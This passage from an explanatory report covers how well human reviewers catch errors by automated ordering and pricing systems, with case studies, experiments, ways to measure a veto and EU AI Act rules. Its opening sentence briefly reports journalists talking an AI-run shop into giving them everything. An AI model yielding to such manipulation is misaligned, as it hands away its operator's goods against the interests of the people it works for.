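In three of these four cases, some of the people best placed to notice the error were profiting from it. Shoppers who saw a one-penny price bought the goods, employees gladly took cheap metal cubes, and the journalists who tested a similar shop in their newsroom talked it into giving them everything. A former Zillow employee told Bloomberg that homeowners were delighted to receive $50,000 more than their homes were worth. A company that relies on complaints to find pricing errors will hear about prices that are too high much sooner than about prices that are too low or offers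 that are too generous.

### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies technology and society, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to people in the analysts' position. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb blame despite having had little control, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

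One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. When a light on the control panel went out, operators believed that a valve had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The valve was stuck open, and much of the early blame fell on the operators.

The former Zillow analyst may have been heading for the same position. He said his employer judged him partly on the accuracy of his valuations, and he worried that the additions would count against him. The complaint doesn't say that anyone punished him for them.

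Such blame could be very unfair to the ten planners in the example, who see and approve only 19 of the 355 serious errors that get through each day. A manager might reasonably be angry about the errors, but disciplining the team for all 355 would do nothing about the exception rule that hides most of them.

Elish's argument doesn't excuse every reviewer. If a planner has ten minutes, a short queue and a working cancel button, and she approves 313.5 units for a product that always sells 100, much of the responsibility is hers. It makes sense to ask which step failed before assigning blame. Whoever wrote the exception rule controls which decisions reach reviewers, and whoever locked the price controls whether reviewers can stop them. Recognizing a mistake depends most on the reviewer, but a manager who gives her 60 orders to check in a day shares responsibility for the ones she misses.

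Blame can also shift from people to software. Zillow told the public that it had been unable to forecast house prices accurately enough. If the employees' account is right, this explanation drew attention away from a decision that managers had made and staff had questioned. Zillow then cut about 1,600 jobs, a quarter of its workforce, and most of those workers presumably had no say in the offers it made on houses. Shareholders sued the company and three of its senior executives.

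### Why known failures don't add up to a failure rate

Public cases can't show how often automated ordering and pricing go badly wrong, or whether they do so more often than people do. Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the number of decisions, and companies seldom publish either. Two hundred serious errors would be one in 10,000 if the software had made 2 million decisions, but one in a million if it had made 200 million.

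The known cases are also unrepresentative. Zillow had to report its losses because it was publicly traded, and the lawsuit revealed details that would otherwise have stayed inside the company. Thousands of shoppers saw RepricerExpress fail. Anthropic ran its shop as an experiment and chose to publish the results. A private wholesaler that over-orders has no reason to tell anyone, and a newspaper would have little interest in a shop that lost $427 because somebody loaded a sales file three times. If 10,000 shops made that mistake, they would lose more than $4 million in total, but none of them would make the news. Some companies don't know about their own failures, especially when an error raises thousands of forecasts by too little to trigger an alert.

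Press coverage can make the kind of system that causes fewer errors look worse. Suppose systems that only advise people lead to 1,000 costly errors a year, and automatic systems lead to 200. If the press reports 1% of the advisory errors and 10% of the automatic ones, because automatic failures make better stories, readers will see 10 advisory failures and 20 automatic ones. AI incident databases that rely on press reports have the same bias, however careful their editors are.

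Errors that somebody stopped are the hardest to find. When a planner notices that sales records have been tripled and deletes the duplicates, the shop receives its usual delivery and there is nothing to report. If reviewers at one company stop 90 of 100 serious errors, and reviewers at another stop none of 10, each company lets 10 errors through. If all of these become public, the two companies have the same number of known failures, and the human veto appears useless in all 20 cases.

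## Ways to keep the veto effective, and how to measure it

In the example of the ten planners, a stricter alert caught far more errors than perfect judgement would have, because most errors never reached a planner. A company should therefore find out at which stage it misses most errors before it pays for a remedy.

### Finding errors that raise no alert

Putting the alerts with the most money at stake at the top of the queue takes little effort, and in the earlier example it more than tripled the share of losses prevented. But this ordering only covers decisions that triggered an alert, and the exception rule in that example misses 160 errors a day, scattered among 197,764 decisions that look normal.

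In a random audit, someone checks a small sample of these unflagged decisions. This is a poor way to catch errors. A planner who spends her whole day auditing can check 60 decisions, and she will find a serious error about once every four weeks. While she audits, the team reads 10% fewer alerts and catches four or five fewer errors a day.

The audit does provide an estimate of how much the exception rule misses, but a precise estimate takes time. If she checks 300 decisions and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, or almost 2,000 errors a day. To bring that upper limit down to 0.1%, she would need to check 3,000 decisions without finding an error, which would take 50 working days. Checking a larger share of the expensive orders makes better use of her time, as long as the company corrects for the uneven sampling when it estimates the overall rate.

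A company can find many mistaken stock orders from its sales figures with little effort. A month after the orders are placed, the software can list every order that was more than double what customers bought. The company then needs audits mainly for errors that the sales figures don't show, such as an order that was too small and sold out, or a file that is still being loaded three times.

### Making errors easier to recognise

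A planner reviewing a forecast of 300 would probably be helped most by seeing which input changed. The screen could show that recorded sales rose from 100 to 300 in a week and that the sales file has three times its usual number of rows. To show this, the company has to store old inputs and work out which change moved the forecast. The display won't help if the error built up slowly, or if the problem is a promotion that nobody entered.

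Showing people how a model works in general seems to do less. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals. Some saw charts of how temperature, time of day and other factors affected the model's predictions. The charts did not significantly increase people's willingness to use the model. The study didn't test whether people notice corrupted data, but such charts seem unlikely to help with that either, because a chart of how temperature affects predicted rentals doesn't show whether the thermometer is working.

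Requiring a reason for each override gives the company a record of which kinds of override help. It also discourages people from objecting, as Beck and colleagues found extra work does in general. A company can reduce this problem by stopping the order as soon as the planner objects and asking for the reason afterwards. The list of reasons should include "looks wrong, cause unknown". The company could also ask for a reason when the planner approves an order far outside the usual range, so that approving isn't always less work than objecting. Some planners will still choose the first reason on the list, regardless of their actual reason.

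The most direct way to test whether planners recognize errors is to plant known ones in the queue. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A retailer could copy a real order, triple the forecast and see whether the planner objects. The system must block the copy from reaching the supplier even if the planner approves it.

If she catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of her recognition rate is 70%, but the true rate could easily be between 48% and 85%. If she catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 78%. Those 100 tests take the place of 100 real alerts. At the earlier rates, reading a real alert saves about $28 on average, so the tests cost the company around $2,800.

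Planting errors also makes errors more common, which should keep planners more alert but makes the measured detection rate higher than it would be in an ordinary queue. The test covers only mistakes that somebody thought to plant.

### Gaining time to stop an order or a price

A company can hold unusually large orders for a few hours so that someone has time to read them. It also has to decide what happens to orders nobody reads. If the system sends the order for 313.5 units after the hold, the hold has only delayed the loss, and if the system cancels it, the shelf will be empty.

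A better rule is to send the usual 113.5 units at once and hold only the extra 200. If the spike is false, the shop loses 27 dollars instead of 427. If it is real, the extra units arrive later, and the shop may have to pay for a second delivery. This rule does not help with orders that are too small.

Companies can release new software in stages too. Suppose a new pricing model would lose 100,000 dollars a day if it were faulty and earn an extra 10,000 if it were sound. Trying it in 5% of shops for one day avoids 95,000 dollars of losses in the first case and forgoes 9,500 dollars of gains in the second. The trial is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above

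9,500 / (95,000 + 9,500) = 9%.

This assumes that staff would notice the fault within the day. A model that orders winter coats in June could pass a one-day trial and still be badly wrong.

Price limits work even when nobody is monitoring them. Huelden and colleagues report that Zalando caps both weekly price changes and total discounts, partly to stop its algorithm from acting on very uncertain forecasts. A rule against selling below cost would have blocked most of the one-penny prices on Amazon, but a shop may have good reason to sell fish below cost on the last day it can be sold. Limits also slow corrections, which is why the RealPage settlement requires the same limit in both directions.

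Huelden and colleagues think some of the discounts set by Zalando's managers were profitable because the managers could exceed limits that constrained the algorithm. A company might therefore let a person exceed a limit that the software can't, and check those cases more closely.

If an error gets past all of this, the company may still be able to reverse it. In the running example, each unsold unit costs 2 dollars, so returning the surplus saves money if the supplier charges a return fee of less than 2 dollars per unit, which is 40% of the 5-dollar price. Sales to customers are harder to undo once the goods have gone out, because customers rarely want to return something they bought at a bargain price.

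Someone also needs the authority to halt the system, which Zillow's analysts allegedly lacked. A company can name one person, with a deputy for nights and weekends, and give them access to stop a single data feed or product group without stopping everything. They also need a fallback, such as the previous day's forecasts. The company has to pay for this cover and accept some mistaken halts, because if it punishes the first one, staff will probably wait too long before the next.

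### Letting people make small changes

Some designs aim to make people more willing to use the software. The best-known one lets people change the software's forecasts, but only slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this by asking people to predict real school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test, with the chance to earn a bonus for accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or a statistical model's, which they knew were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The researchers randomly varied how much people who chose the model could change its forecasts.

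| Changes allowed | Chose the model, first experiment (288 people) | Chose the model, second experiment (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Any change, but to only 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | – |

People liked being allowed to move a forecast by 2 percentiles almost as much as being allowed to move it by 10. In both experiments, people who could change the forecasts were more accurate because more of them used the model.

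A third experiment, with 818 people, tested whether this lasted once people had seen the model's mistakes. After a first round with feedback, participants chose a method for the second. Those who adjusted the model by up to 10 percentiles were wrong by 17.9 on average, compared with 20.3 for those who adjusted it freely and 24.5 for those who used only their own forecasts. Those who used the model unchanged were wrong by 18.2, not significantly different from 17.9. Because participants chose their own method, these averages partly reflect differences between the people who chose each one. But the researchers controlled which methods people were offered, and those offered limited changes did better than those offered unlimited ones.

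Two later studies replicated the main finding. Bohlen and colleagues did so with bicycle rentals, where the limit was 50 bicycles an hour and the model's average error was 80. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* also found that letting people influence an algorithm's input reduced their aversion less than letting them change its output.

Limited adjustment can reduce distrust, but it makes a poor veto, as the earlier example of a 5% limit showed. Dietvorst's participants saw the same nine facts about each student as the model did, so they had no private information to add. The researchers warn that tight limits may not improve accuracy when people know something important that the algorithm doesn't.

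A company could let planners change any forecast by up to 5% and give them a separate button to report suspect data. Pressing it would hold the order until someone had checked the sales file. Planners might start using the button to get round the 5% limit, so the company would need to track how often these checks found a real fault.

### Assigning some decisions to people in advance

A company can also decide in advance which decisions to leave to people and which to software. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2024), in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, studied this at a US company that sells aluminium to other businesses. Its salespeople set a price each time a customer asked for a quote. For each salesperson, the researchers built a model that imitated her past pricing, using data such as the cost of the metal, the size of the order and the customer's history. The model had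 no data on how desperate a customer sounded on the phone.

The company considered automatic prices too risky to try, so the experiment tested only recommendations. It ran for eight working days and covered 2,075 quotes. The salesperson first entered her own price. For about 58% of quotes, chosen at random, she then received an email showing the model's price, and for the rest she received a similar email without it. Either way, she could revise her price before sending it to the customer.

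Average profit per product quoted was $105.11 with the recommendation and $94.16 without, a gain of more than 11%. The gain came from customers accepting more quotes, not from higher profit on each sale. Salespeople moved their prices towards the model's in 19% of cases when they could see the recommendation and 14% when they couldn't, so a fairly small change in behaviour seems to have had a large effect.

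Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer attribute the model's advantage over the salesperson it imitated to consistency, since it applied that person's usual pricing policy every day. Salespeople tended to charge less, and to follow the model less, the day after many customers had accepted their quotes. In older data, they charged less than their models until they reached their monthly bonus target, and then charged more.

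The researchers then simulated what would have happened if the model had set the prices. They estimated how likely customers were to accept each price and applied this to 11,621 quotes from a six-month period. Expected profit was about $2.42 million with the salespeople's prices and $2.54 million (4.9% more) with the model's. They also simulated a hybrid, in which a second model predicted whether the salesperson's price or the first model's would earn more on each quote. The hybrid assigned 32% of quotes to salespeople and raised expected profit to $2.61 million, 7.8% more than with the salespeople's prices alone.

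These last two figures come from simulations and are less reliable than the 11%. The estimate of customers' behaviour leaves out whatever the salesperson learned on the phone, so it may undervalue her prices in the cases where she knew most.

Salespeople tended to do better on quotes with many items and on those with unusually high or low costs or weights. Sending these quotes to people would also help catch some gross errors. A cost with an extra zero would probably look extreme enough to go to a person, but a cost that is 8% too high would not.

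Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer also simulated a simpler rule that used the salesperson's price only when it was far from the model's. They assumed that small differences were probably noise and that large ones probably reflected private information. Simulated profit rose by 6.7%. This fits Fildes and Goodwin's finding that large changes to forecasts tend to be better than small ones. But the rule saves no work, because the salesperson has to price every quote before the two prices can be compared.

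The best division of decisions between people and algorithms may also change over time. CRA reports that early human intervention is valuable because it improves what a pricing algorithm learns, while later intervention is most valuable for correcting the algorithm's errors. This suggests giving people more say over a new product at first, and less as sales data accumulate.

### Measuring a veto

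A company can judge a veto by the share of serious errors it stops, the share of overrides that were right, the time people take to stop an error, and the net profit. The last of these is

net profit = S × L − G × C − W,

where S is the number of serious errors stopped in time, L the loss avoided on each, G the number of good orders overridden, C the cost of each of those, and W the reviewers' pay.

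Suppose two teams each oversee 10,000 orders a week, of which 100 are seriously wrong, and suppliers dispatch the goods after four hours. Stopping a wrong order saves 376 dollars. Overriding a good one costs 40 dollars on average, since most of these orders still arrive, but late. Each team earns 3,000 dollars a week.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Orders overridden | 200 | 200 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
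| Overrides of wrong orders | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong orders stopped before dispatch | 70 | 10 |
| Good orders overridden | 120 | 160 |
| Share of serious errors stopped | 70% | 10% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 40% | 20% |
| Typical time to override | 2 hours | 9 hours |
| Net profit per week | $18,520 | −$5,640 |

Both teams have an override rate of 2%, but Team A earns the company $18,520 a week, while Team B loses it $5,640. Team B's biggest problem is that it acts too slowly. If it had acted in time to stop all 40 wrong orders that it recognised, it would have earned the company $5,640 instead of losing that amount.

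The first two measures are easy to game separately. A team can be right every time by overriding only one obviously absurd order a week, or stop every error by overriding everything. The time taken to stop an error can also mislead if the company counts only errors that somebody stopped, because this leaves out the slowest cases.

The number of wrong orders is the hardest figure to obtain, though a company can estimate it from random audits and later sales figures. The cost of overriding a good order is almost as hard to measure, because the company never sees what the original order would have earned.

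### Ignoring some overrides at random

The best way to measure the effect of overrides is to ignore a few at random and compare the results with those of the overrides that were followed. Comparing the orders planners changed with the ones they left alone would be misleading, because planners pick out the unusual ones. Ignoring an override is also the only way to see what happens when a decision that a person would have blocked goes ahead.

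Suppose planners make 2,000 overrides a month and the company ignores 10% of them. If each override really adds 3 dollars of profit, the test costs 600 dollars a month. The result takes time, because profit varies for many other reasons. If it typically varies by 50 dollars from order to order, the uncertainty (one standard error) in the estimated benefit after a month is

50 × √(1/1,800 + 1/200) ≈ 3.7 dollars,

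which is more than the benefit itself. After a year it falls to about 1.1 dollars, and a benefit of 3 dollars would stand out. Ignoring half of the overrides would give an answer much sooner but would cost five times as much each month.

Zalando's experiments show some of the difficulties of testing overrides. If a test blocks the discount on one pair of boots but allows it on a similar pair, customers may switch to the discounted pair, which makes the discount look more effective than it is. Huelden and colleagues reduced this problem by grouping similar products and blocking or allowing overrides for each group as a whole. The effects of a test can also spread through the pricing software. When the second experiment blocked managers' discounts, prices across the treated products as a whole fell very slightly, probably because the algorithm was balancing the overall price level.

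Zalando also limited its risk by starting with the overrides it expected to perform worst. Other companies could honour every override where a mistake might cost more than a set sum or leave a patient without medicine. The test would then not cover those cases, so the company would have to rely on planted errors to see whether people recognise mistakes in them.

Keeping an experiment secret, as Zalando did with its first, stops people from changing their behaviour, but could do lasting damage to trust if they found out. A company could instead announce that it will ignore a small share of low-stakes overrides, without saying which. Some planners may then try less hard, though they have little reason to if 90% of their overrides still take effect.

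### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it with a button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum share of decisions that a person has to see.

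Ordinary software for ordering stock, pricing goods or planning production almost certainly falls outside Article 14, which covers only high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment, or because it has one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act.

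Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) gives employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing as examples of these uses, but not the pricing of retail goods such as coats.

A retailer could still come under the rule through related software. A program that uses the demand forecast to decide how many people a shop needs on Saturday is probably exempt, but it may count as an employment system if it also chooses who works based on employees' behaviour or personal traits. Under *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, lenders and insurers must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using high-risk systems to judge creditworthiness or set insurance prices.

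*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, makes it clearer that most planning software is exempt. Under the amendment, a system intended only for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation doesn't perform a safety function. Software that schedules a factory's machines therefore doesn't become high-risk merely because the machines are regulated.

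The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. As of December 2026, Article 14 therefore doesn't bind anyone yet. The regulation cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities among the reasons for the delay. The Commission's guidelines are also unfinished, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) says they won't be binding even when final.

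One duty does apply to ordinary retailers, because any organisation that uses an AI system in its work must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy. Before the amendment softened this duty, organisations had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. Training planners to recognise automation bias would be a sensible way to comply, but the law doesn't require a retailer to let them veto an order.

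### Should people stop vetoing single decisions?

Some companies may do better to stop checking individual orders and control only the system's goals, its limits and the power to shut it down. Reading a routine order picked at random costs about 5 dollars of a planner's time but saves only about 53 cents on average, if 0.2% of orders are seriously wrong and the planner recognises 70% of the errors. A limit on order size costs almost nothing per order and works at any hour.

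At Zalando, category managers propose discounts, and pricing managers then approve or reject them in batches that can contain thousands of products. The pricing managers check whether the overall level of discounts suits the country's business plan and don't judge individual prices.

Zillow is the strongest counterexample. If the shareholders' account is right, managers there used their full control over goals and limits to raise the offers too far. The analysts who priced individual houses noticed the problem. A company without such analysts would have discovered it only when the losses appeared in its totals.

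People who deal with individual cases also have information that a general limit can't include, such as a supplier's warning about a part that often fails. They may resist losing control over results, and the finding in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* suggests that a say in the algorithm's design won't fully make up for that loss. Someone who never reviews individual orders may not know what a normal one looks like when she has to decide whether to shut the system down.

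A company can end mandatory order reviews and still let employees stop an order. Most of the savings come from ending the reviews, which take eight minutes per order. A warehouse worker who sees 313.5 units on a delivery schedule can still raise the alarm.

That right can be expensive if people use it freely, as the first car-parts experiment showed. A company could limit the cost by letting a veto on an established, low-margin product expire after a day unless someone finds a fault in the data. For new products, complicated quotes and decisions that are hard to reverse, it has better reason to let the veto stand until a person withdraws it.
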